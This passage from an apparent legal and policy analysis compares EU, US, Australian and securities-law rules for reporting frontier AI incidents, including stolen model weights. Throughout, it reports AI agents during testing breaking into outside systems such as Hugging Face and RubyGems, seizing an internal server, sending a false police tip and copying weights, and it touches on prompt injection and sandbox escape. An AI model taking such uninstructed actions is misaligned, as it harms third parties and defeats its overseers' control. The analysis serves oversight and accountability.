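2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
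4. serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is much lower than the American one. A single death is enough, and property damage must be serious but need not approach $1 billion. Like most of the American definition, the EU definition depends on harm that has already happened, and it does not mention stolen weights or breaches of computer systems. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many terms vague or undefined, and that industry has widely criticized this.

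The Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models partly fill the gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents too. They are a guide to how the Commission is likely to enforce the Act, but they can't amend it, and a court could read the Act's definition more narrowly. They are easy to confuse with the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which also deals with serious incidents but covers a separate duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That duty is meant to give early warning to the national authorities that supervise those systems.

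The most detailed rules are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted. The ninth commitment in its safety and security chapter covers incident reporting (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission's power to fine comes from the Act, so if a signatory filed a report on day nine instead of day five, the Commission would still have to show undue delay, although the missed deadline would be good evidence of it.

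### What signatories must report and when

The Code sets a different deadline for the initial report depending on what the model's involvement led to.

| Outcome | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights by the model itself or an intruder | 5 days |
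| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Companies have half as much time to report a security breach as to report a death. The shorter deadline makes sense if the purpose is containment, since a government can still act against a thief or an active intruder.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the event is enough. OpenAI recognised its own agents in the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due by 25 July. An earlier report may have been due by 10 July, the day before that intrusion began, because on 5 July OpenAI's staff had found that agents had taken administrator-level control of one of the company's own servers. That deadline would apply only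 if the takeover counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI could argue that losing control of an internal server during a test was not serious enough.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. A five-day deadline counted from that date would have fallen on 17 August, more than three weeks before the company emailed the Australian agency. However, the report would have gone to Brussels, and it is doubtful that European rules cover a breach of an Australian government website.

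The initial report must cover seven points:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. which model was involved
5. what material exists on the model's role
6. what the company has done or plans to do in response
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

This is considerably more than California requires. For example, the chain of events in a report on Hugging Face should include the warning signs from late May, which a report to California could leave out.

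Companies supply all this to the best of their knowledge and note whatever they don't yet know. They must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days. The analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and the safeguards that failed, isn't due until the final report, which also describes any related patterns the company has noticed. The Frontier Model Forum's complaint about deadlines that assume a finished investigation therefore has little force against the Code. The 60 days could start very late, because an incident counts as resolved only once the company has taken corrective measures and dealt with the related risks, but the four-week updates keep the AI Office informed in the meantime.

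Samwald and colleagues also tried to address late detection. Signatories must check sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers for incidents involving their models, and tell outsiders how to report one. They must keep relevant records from before and after an incident, since they may otherwise lose or overwrite the evidence before they need it. They must keep incident documentation for at least five years. These requirements don't guarantee that a company will notice a breach.

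On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a form for these reports that follows the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing the form is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code gives the same assurance and applies the Act's confidentiality rules to reports. But the assurance is not a safe harbour, because it doesn't limit how the Commission may use the facts in a report.

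A near miss alone does not require a report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Act never mentions near misses, while the Code makes companies use them internally. Signatories must consider them when identifying risks, and must reassess their whole safety framework if near misses suggest that a model's risks have become unacceptable. The AI Office would then receive the revised framework within five business days of its approval, but might not learn of the events that prompted the revision.

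### Stolen weights under the Code

Suppose again that an intruder copies a model's weights on 1 March and the developer confirms the theft on 3 March, before anyone has used the copy. Under the Code, the initial report would be due by 8 March. The glossary defines exfiltration as access to weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by "an unauthorised actor". This covers human thieves, as well as intruders who gain access to the weights without taking them.

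One weakness in the drafting is that the reporting measure applies when the involvement of a company's model "led to" a breach. That wording fits an agent breaking into a server better than a person stealing a model, because a stolen model does not cause its own theft. This is probably just clumsy wording, since the examples in the same sentence of the measure include exfiltration.

The other, more serious weakness is that the Act's definition prevails where the Code uses a term that the Act defines, such as "serious incident". A company could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four statutory harms. On that reading, the theft on 1 March would not be reportable until it caused one of those harms, much as in California.

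The better reading is that the theft is reportable. Signatories agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose and together with the AI Office's guidance, and the Commission's guidelines count serious breaches as serious incidents. It would also be odd to name the exfiltration of weights as an example if most thefts fell outside the rule. But putting an important trigger in a voluntary code instead of the statute leaves room for this dispute, so a drafter who wants to cover stolen weights should put them in the legal definition.

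### Who signed, and what binds the rest

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code by July 2026. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules. Meta did not sign. Seven of the twelve developers compared earlier have therefore accepted fixed deadlines for reporting incidents to a government body, though none of the twelve is known to have set such a deadline in its own safety policy.

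Article 55 binds Meta and any other provider of such a model on the EU market, whether or not it signs the Code of Practice. Providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office now expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its contents in another way. A US address also "does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach", the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web.

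A company that doesn't sign the Code avoids committing to report within a specific number of days. If Meta took three weeks to investigate a theft before reporting it, it could argue that none of the delay was undue. The Commission could answer that seven competitors had agreed to report within five days. Meta could also argue more easily that a theft without harm isn't a serious incident, because it has not accepted the Code's list and the guidelines alone do not bind it.

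### Whether the 2026 incidents were reportable

The disagreement over the 2026 incidents concerns both the kind of harm they did and when they happened.

The incidents fit the Act's list of harms poorly. None is known to have killed anyone or permanently disrupted critical infrastructure. An intrusion into a company's servers might be serious harm to property, but the Act does not define how serious the harm must be. Hennis checked the German wiki incident against the definition and found that it matched none of the four outcomes. The case for counting the Hugging Face intrusion as a serious incident is much stronger because it was plainly a cyberattack, which the Code names, but the company would still have to accept that the Code can extend the Act's list.

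A harder problem is that the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, and nearly all of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission rejects this, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it can enforce the Act against any provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control "affects the EU's internal market", as The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports.

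The wording of Article 55 gives the Commission some support. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models, and including development would make little sense if nothing before release counted. However, "development" appears in the duty to assess risks, not in the duty to report incidents, so it better supports a claim that a company tested a model carelessly than a claim that it failed to file a report. The Code goes further, since signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which expressly includes development before release.

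*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Suppose two companies run the same hacking test, one on a version of a model it already sells in Europe and the other on a prototype it has not released anywhere, and both agents break into an outside company. The prototype's developer has a much better claim to the research exemption, even though the victim is no better off and the prototype may well be the more capable model. A rule meant to give early warning should instead be more likely to cover the prototype.

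Regnier's condition about the internal market produces another odd result, because the known OpenAI incident with the clearest European connection, the one involving a German-language wiki, did the least obvious harm. Soares describes Hugging Face as an American company, but an attack on a platform that hosts other people's models could easily affect European users. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic which of their incidents affected organisations in the EU, presumably because its argument depends on the answer.

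The Commission's position is reasonable, but no known court ruling has tested it. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported in September that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend to escapes from testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, noted in the agency story carried by The New Indian Express that developers must deal with safety risks before they release a model, whereas the recent incidents happened during tests. He added that other EU laws, including those on cybersecurity and data protection, also apply.

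### Which incidents OpenAI reported

On 31 July, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the summer's intrusions before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach a day after recognising the agents as its own. If the officials were right, OpenAI comfortably met the Code's five-day deadline, assuming the deadline runs from 20 July.

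OpenAI also filed a formal report on the Hugging Face incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September. The reporting record for the other incidents is worse or less clear.

| Incident | Formal report to the AI Office | Main difficulty in calling it a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | It happened during testing |
| German wiki | Accounts conflict | None of the four statutory harms is obvious |
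| RubyGems | None by 18 September | OpenAI disputes what its agents did |

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode. Hennis and the press reports of 7 September said the Commission had confirmed a filing, while Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not reported the episode. Both accounts seem to rest on the same remarks by Regnier, who said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. One side probably misunderstood which incident he meant. It is safer to treat the filing as unconfirmed until the Commission or OpenAI gives a date for it.

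A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. Independent researchers had publicly attributed the May attack to OpenAI's agents on 11 September. If OpenAI first learned of its agents' role that day, the Code's deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach would have expired on 16 September. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security weaknesses. If OpenAI's account is right, there may have been no serious incident to report. But a company only has to suspect with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved, and detailed public evidence from outside researchers might well meet that standard.

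Euractiv inferred that OpenAI reads the reporting duty narrowly and reports only its most serious incidents. Hennis concluded instead that OpenAI had reported the wiki, though it may not have had to, because a narrow reading would have looked bad after it promised more openness. Who is right depends largely on whether OpenAI filed a report on the wiki. Either way, OpenAI decides which incidents meet the reporting threshold, and the AI Office must rely on journalists and researchers to learn about the rest.

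Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, more or less conceded this in Lisbon on 9 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but said that the Commission lacked a full picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She added that the companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes her as saying that companies always need to report any incident, which is a broader duty than the one in the Act.

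### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion. The Commission can now investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

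The AI Office began with requests for information. According to Mondaq, these are a preliminary tool for checking compliance, and sending one does not mean that the Commission has found a breach. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model and require changes, and in serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU. Righini pointed out that the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request or giving misleading answers, even if it proves no other violation.

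Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, but Mätzler gives 24 August. His date may be more reliable because his firm represents AI providers and he saw the process from the recipients' side. More than 30 of the recipients had not published the required summaries of their training data, so most of these requests did not concern security incidents. A separate set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

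On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's intrusions. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were new, because the ones Virkkunen described in a speech on 14 October covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, as the August requests had.

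Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November. The questions covered how many incidents had occurred, which ones had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices since. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. The two requests may have been those sent in August and November, in which case the October stories would be late reports of the August letters. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the breaches to October.

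More than three months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had to ask how many incidents there had been, which suggests that it had not learned the number from incident reports alone. It may also struggle to process fuller reports, because the AI Office has around 125 staff for all its work, which Benifei considers nowhere near enough.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. Formal proceedings would go further than a request for information but would not be a finding that either company broke the law. As of 6 December, the Commission had said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

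The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but did not mention late or missing incident reports. A risk-assessment case would test whether the Act applies to models before release, but it might never settle which incidents a developer has to report. The RubyGems episode would test that question more directly, because the Commission already had its enforcement powers when researchers exposed the episode, and OpenAI filed no formal report in the following week.

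## Federal measures in the United States and proposals in Australia

No US federal statute requires an AI developer to tell the government that an intruder has copied its model, or that its own AI agents have broken into someone else's systems. A general reporting rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA might cover some of these events, but Congress did not write the underlying law with AI developers in mind. The president does not usually regulate private companies by executive order. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three departments 60 days to act on the secure deployment of frontier models, but those instructions do not require companies to report anything.

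No federal statute requires companies to report frontier AI security incidents. Federal officials have publicly demanded that companies report them and have begun designing a system to receive the reports. They have also obtained voluntary promises from six companies and published guidance on incidents during training and testing. Members of Congress have introduced bills.

### The task force's demand

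On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

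Within days, the task force was responding to the visa applications that an Anthropic model had submitted. Its leaders told the news site Axios that companies had a national security duty to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes their warning that delayed notification "will not be tolerated".

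The statement lacks most of what a company would need to comply. It does not define an incident. A stolen model presumably counts, but a company could not tell whether it must also report every successful jailbreak, or an agent that left messages on a public website without damaging anything. "Immediately" does not set a deadline unless officials say when the period starts. According to Hoefer, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. Anthropic was fairly quick if the period started at detection, but more than two months late if it started when the tip was sent, which is how the police counted.

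The third omission is a penalty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the Axios report, notes that the task force did not specify how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report. A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, so ignoring the demand would not break any law.

Officials still have ways to press companies. Clayton said the task force had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected by its model patch their systems. Officials have also named export controls as a possible option. These could restrict where a company sells its technology, but they are a clumsy punishment for a late report. Pressure could also come from a committee that the task force plans to set up to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, with the Justice Department and the FTC among its members. The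 FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might be able to pursue a developer that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one. Officials can use these measures only if they learn about the incident some other way.

The administration has given mixed signals about whether it wants a binding rule. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* cites the White House as saying that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. NDTV adds that Trump has rejected calls for more regulation because he thinks it would hinder the United States in competition with China. But two days after the meeting, Clayton cited the visa incident as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

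### Michael's early-warning system

Michael is responsible for turning the demand into a procedure. According to the White House account, the aim is to create protocols through which developers would give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. The list is broad enough to include both attacks on a developer and attacks by its models. It would probably cover an intruder copying model weights, since that is a breach even if nobody has used the copy.

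In the latest public news of the work, Michael told the task force on 12 November about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* cites an official statement that gave no draft text, reporting trigger or starting date. "National standards" could mean a rule, a form or another set of recommendations.

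At the same meeting, officials discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure providers to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The proposal reported that month would similarly protect AI companies by limiting their liability for 12 months if they report serious incidents. Voluntary information sharing between businesses and the government also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection for some defensive monitoring. CNA noted that the act was due to expire in December 2026.

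The task force has 120 days to finish its work, but accounts differ on when the period began. MeriTalk says the task force has 120 days from its creation to send recommendations to the president, a period that would end on 1 February 2027 if counted from 4 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts from the adoption of the task force's charter on 15 October, so the deadline would be 12 February. New York's reporting law will take effect before either deadline.

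### The White House Accord

The White House Accord is a set of commitments that AI executives signed with Trump in late September, before the task force existed. Trump has called it "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also agreed to try to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Executives pledged to meet regularly to set industry best practices.

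None of the commitments that the White House or the press has described is a promise to report incidents to the government. A company whose agent broke into another company's server would break its promise about access, but that promise does not require it to tell anyone.

The companies could have added incident reporting when they met the task force on 3 December to set dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the results. By 31 December each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. Neither this list nor the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*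 include incident reporting.

These measures could still help with late detection, which accounted for much of the delay in 2026. An internal team that watches for models reaching outside systems might find a break-in within days instead of months. An auditor might also notice an incident the company had kept quiet about. But the auditors have no binding deadline, and neither they nor the internal team are known to have a duty to report what they find to the government.

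Six companies have signed the Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest American developers, have not, so a reporting promise in the Accord would not cover them.

### What counts as a control incident

The most precise federal text is the guidance NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October. It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

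They define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by the operator. These limits can be policies, controls or security measures, and they must be intended to define the task or ensure human oversight. They can also be implicit, so a developer that tells an agent to fill in a practice form does not have to add that it should leave the government's real form alone.

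The federal definition does not require harm. Hoefer notes that an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer, which makes the definition much broader than the ones in state and European law. The German wiki episode injured nobody, so California's law did not cover it, and it matched none of the four harms in the EU AI Act. It fits the federal definition well, because agents contacted outsiders without permission, and National Law Review lists unauthorised communication with external parties among the agencies' examples. The other examples are moving physical machinery without authorisation, making unauthorised financial transactions and exploiting a weakness caused by human error.

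Because the federal definition does not require harm, it could also produce earlier warnings. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of one of the company's own servers. That already met the federal definition of a control incident, six days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. The guidance did not exist yet, but it would have given a company following it a reason to contact the government at that point.

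"Significant" leaves the developer some judgement. An agent that opens one file outside its working folder has crossed a limit, but a company that reported every such case would send the agency a large number of trivial reports. The word also lets a company that would rather not report an incident argue that it was not significant.

### "Uninstructed" and the attacker's agent

An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The main definition therefore excludes prompt injection and the actions of a model with a planted backdoor.

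The exclusion makes sense for research, because an agency studying why models exceed their limits learns little from a model that an attacker steered. Hoefer points out that a jailbreak and an agent acting independently can produce similar headlines but are very different events. Existing cybersecurity practice is also more useful against an attacker than against a model that misbehaves on its own.

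It is harder to use as a trigger for reporting, because a developer may have to search thousands of pages of logs to learn where an instruction came from. Two kinds of case could stay unclear even after an investigation. First, an operator may have given a broad instruction. OpenAI directed agents to hack as part of a test but did not direct them to hack Hugging Face, so the better view is that the attack was uninstructed. Second, an attacker might start an agent on a task that the agent then takes much further than asked. The agencies exclude incidents caused primarily by attacker-directed actions, so they could still count what the agent did beyond the attacker's request.

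An agent that copies its own weights to an outside server without instructions causes a control incident. A human who steals model weights causes a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because no agent has exceeded its limits. A company therefore has to check both definitions before concluding that it has nothing to report.

### Near misses

The agencies define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose an engineer discovers that a test environment has been open to the internet for a week, and the logs show that no agent used the connection. This would be a near miss because an agent could easily have crossed a limit, though none did.

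Because a control incident does not require harm, some events that other reporting systems would treat as near misses are full incidents here. An agent that used the open connection only to look at a stranger's server might already have caused a control incident. If a drafter borrowed the federal term "near miss" for a law based on harm, it would cover different events from those the agencies had in mind.

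Hoefer argues for collecting reports of near misses because a series of them can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while a single accident shows only what failed that time. Over time, the reports could also show which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. This matters to companies too, because it could justify dropping precautions that achieve little.

### What the agencies ask companies to report

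Three of the ten practices cover reporting, one each for affected parties, the government and the public, and the agencies intend companies to use them throughout an incident, not only at the end. Under the first, the developer notifies anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target, such as a company whose server the agent passed through. The developer also gives their security staff timelines and transcripts of the agent's actions. Under the second, the developer first meets its legal duties to report, including any to CISA and law enforcement, and then reports voluntarily to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA.

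The agencies want the voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, rather than only on which system it compromised. Such reports are more useful than California's form, which requires a short description and no explanation of the cause, but they take longer to produce. Companies can partly reduce that time by preserving the right evidence, and the agencies recommend keeping logs of an agent's reasoning and of the actions its controls rejected. They also recommend that humans verify key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family than the one under investigation. Without these checks, a model could supply the official account of its own behaviour.

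The guidance sensibly puts legal duties first, but most control incidents may not trigger any. The government would then learn of an incident only through a voluntary report, which a company can decline to send. The guidance also divides information among several bodies. CISA might receive the legally required report on a break-in while NIST and the NSA receive the explanation of why an agent did it, and Michael's system may add another recipient.

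National Law Review notes that the agencies did not address legal privilege, the protection that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. This omission gives companies a reason to be careful about what they write, and the publication advises them to run investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate. The advice is ordinary, but it is in tension with the agencies' request for a candid explanation, because a report sent to NIST in full would be hard to keep confidential.

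The guidance may still have some effect without becoming law. National Law Review expects its definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence that parties demand in lawsuits, and its practices to become a benchmark that courts and others use for reasonable conduct. If that happens, a company that never reports control incidents could find it harder to defend itself after such an incident hurts someone. No court is known to have used the guidance this way yet.

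MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine what AI-specific reporting and information-sharing require, including how reports should convey technical evidence. It also plans to create a community of organisations that exchange lessons from incidents.

### The missing advice for victims

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga argues that the agencies wrote for the wrong audience. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which agents acted without authorisation during training or testing, and about half of these cases reached an outside party. None of the named victims was training or testing an agent at the time.

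The criticism is partly unfair, since the first reporting practice is about notifying victims, and developers usually hold the best evidence. But a victim that receives such a notice gets little help with what to do next. The agencies tell a developer to revoke the stolen credentials it controls, so the victim has to find and cancel the rest. The exclusion of prompt injection also looks odd from the victim's side, because a company whose files an agent deleted suffers the same loss whether or not an attacker was directing the agent.

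The executive's most useful point for a reporting rule is that victims can lose their evidence before a developer confirms a break-in. Many organisations delete their security logs after about 90 days, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. A victim that kept logs for the usual period and had not noticed the break-in itself would by then have lost its own record and would have to rely on the developer's account. Mitiga has a commercial interest in persuading companies to improve their own monitoring, but that doesn't change the gap between the two periods.

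### Bills in Congress

Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill that has not become law, would create a federal duty to report incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days. In the gravest cases, Congress would be notified within 48 hours. Reportable events include the theft of model weights, which California's law covers only after somebody has been hurt.

The Department of Commerce is a plausible recipient because it includes NIST, whose centre already invites voluntary reports and could help assess mandatory ones. The department also administers many export controls, so it has an interest in models copied by foreign thieves. The seven-day deadline is a compromise between the five days that the European code gives its signatories to report a serious security breach and the 15 days that California allows. If the clock starts when a developer confirms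 a theft, seven days is soon enough to warn other developers but slow for anyone trying to catch the thief.

A federal deadline of seven days might also fail to satisfy some state laws. California, New York and Illinois let a developer follow a designated federal standard if it is substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. California could easily accept seven days, but New York and Illinois, which have 72-hour deadlines, might not. Developers would then have to meet both the federal and state deadlines.

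The Vanguard USA describes a narrower Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Linking the duty to defence contracts would give the government an obvious way to enforce it, but the bill would not cover developers that do not sell to the Pentagon, however capable their models.

| Measure | Status | What it covers | Deadline | Recipient | Stolen weights |
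|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force's demand | Announced, without legal force | Incidents involving a company's models | "Immediately" | Federal government | Presumably |
| Michael's early-warning system | In design | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues | Not announced | Federal government | Probably |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, six companies | No known reporting promise | — | — | No |
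| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | None that binds | NIST and NSA | Only if an agent takes them uninstructed |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Listed events | Seven days | Department of Commerce | Yes |
| Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers | Bill | Security incidents | 72 hours | — | Depends on the definition |

### Australia's proposed standards

Australia has proposed national standards on frontier AI incidents, but they do not yet oblige any developer to report. The obvious test case is the Medicare portal break-in, which the government learned of about 12 weeks later from an OpenAI email.

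A deadline running from discovery would have protected evidence as well as bringing that email forward. On 17 September, two days after staff at Services Australia confirmed the weakness, an agency that deleted its logs after 90 days would have begun to lose its record of the break-in.

Standards addressed only to developers would not shorten the nine days the news took to reach the officials responsible for cybersecurity and AI safety. Australia would also need to publish a contact point that is staffed at night and on weekends, and to tell its agencies whom they must call if they receive a notice instead.

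Enforcement would be difficult too, because the leading frontier developers are based abroad. The EU deals with this by applying its rules to any provider that places a model on the European market. Australia could do the same, or make reporting a condition of government contracts. But a contract condition would not cover a developer that had sold the government nothing, even if its agent broke into a government website.

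## Whether general cybersecurity laws would catch a stolen model

AI developers are also subject to general cybersecurity laws, which might require them to report a stolen model even where the AI laws do not. The main candidates are a US securities rule, the critical infrastructure law CIRCIA, data breach laws, the EU's NIS2 directive and China's national incident reporting measures.

A hypothetical case makes these laws easier to compare. An intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model on day 0, a Monday. On day 10 the developer notices that a large amount of data has left the server holding the weights, and on day 14 its investigators confirm that the intruder has a complete copy. The intruder takes no personal data, nobody is hurt, and the developer's services keep running. The developer is a large American company that sells access to its other models in Europe and has signed the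 EU's code of practice. It may be privately held or publicly traded.

### The US securities rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, requires public companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. The SEC (2023) defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's information systems or the information in them. Copying secret weights clearly meets this definition. A control incident may not, because an agent can break into a third party's server without putting the developer's own systems at risk.

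An incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably think it important to an investment decision. A company that judges an incident material must file a public statement on Form 8-K within four business days. It must make that judgement "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but there is no fixed deadline. The SEC explains that when an intruder reaches a company's "crown jewels", the company may know enough to judge the incident material long before it knows the full extent. Postponing a board committee's meeting to gain time would count as unreasonable delay.

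A listed developer that decided on day 14 that the theft was material would have to file by Friday, day 18. If it reasonably needed another week to decide, the deadline would move to day 25.

Two companies could lose equally dangerous models and reach different conclusions about whether the theft is material, because materiality depends on the company as much as on the model. For a developer whose whole business is its models, losing the next one is clearly important to shareholders. Alphabet or Microsoft could argue that one unreleased model is a small part of a very large business. Even they would have to consider the question seriously, though, because the SEC refused to set a financial threshold and lists damage to competitiveness and possible regulatory investigations among the effects that can be material.

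The filing is also a poor way to alert officials. It is a public disclosure for investors, so officials learn of the theft at the same time as everyone else, and the thief can read it too. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and impact, but can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. Critics of the draft rule warned that publicity could tip off attackers. The SEC accepted that some risk remained and decided that investors' need for timely information justified it.

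The US attorney general can postpone a filing that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances a further 60. All three periods together would take the invented case to day 138. Someone would have to explain the theft to the Justice Department to get the delay, so a company that wanted to avoid publicity might give the government a fuller and earlier account than the filing would.

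A privately held developer has no duty under this rule unless it has reporting duties under the Securities Exchange Act, for example because it has sold bonds to the public. If a private developer's weights were stolen from a listed cloud company's servers, the cloud company would have to consider whether the theft was material to its own shareholders.

The rule remains in force but may change. In January 2026, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for comments on reforming the cybersecurity disclosures. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association and four other trade groups asked the SEC in response to abolish the four-day filing. Companies would then go back to disclosing material incidents under general principles. If the SEC keeps specific cybersecurity rules, the groups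 want it to define an incident by its impact, as bank regulators do. A theft that leaves every system running could be harder to fit into that definition.

### CIRCIA

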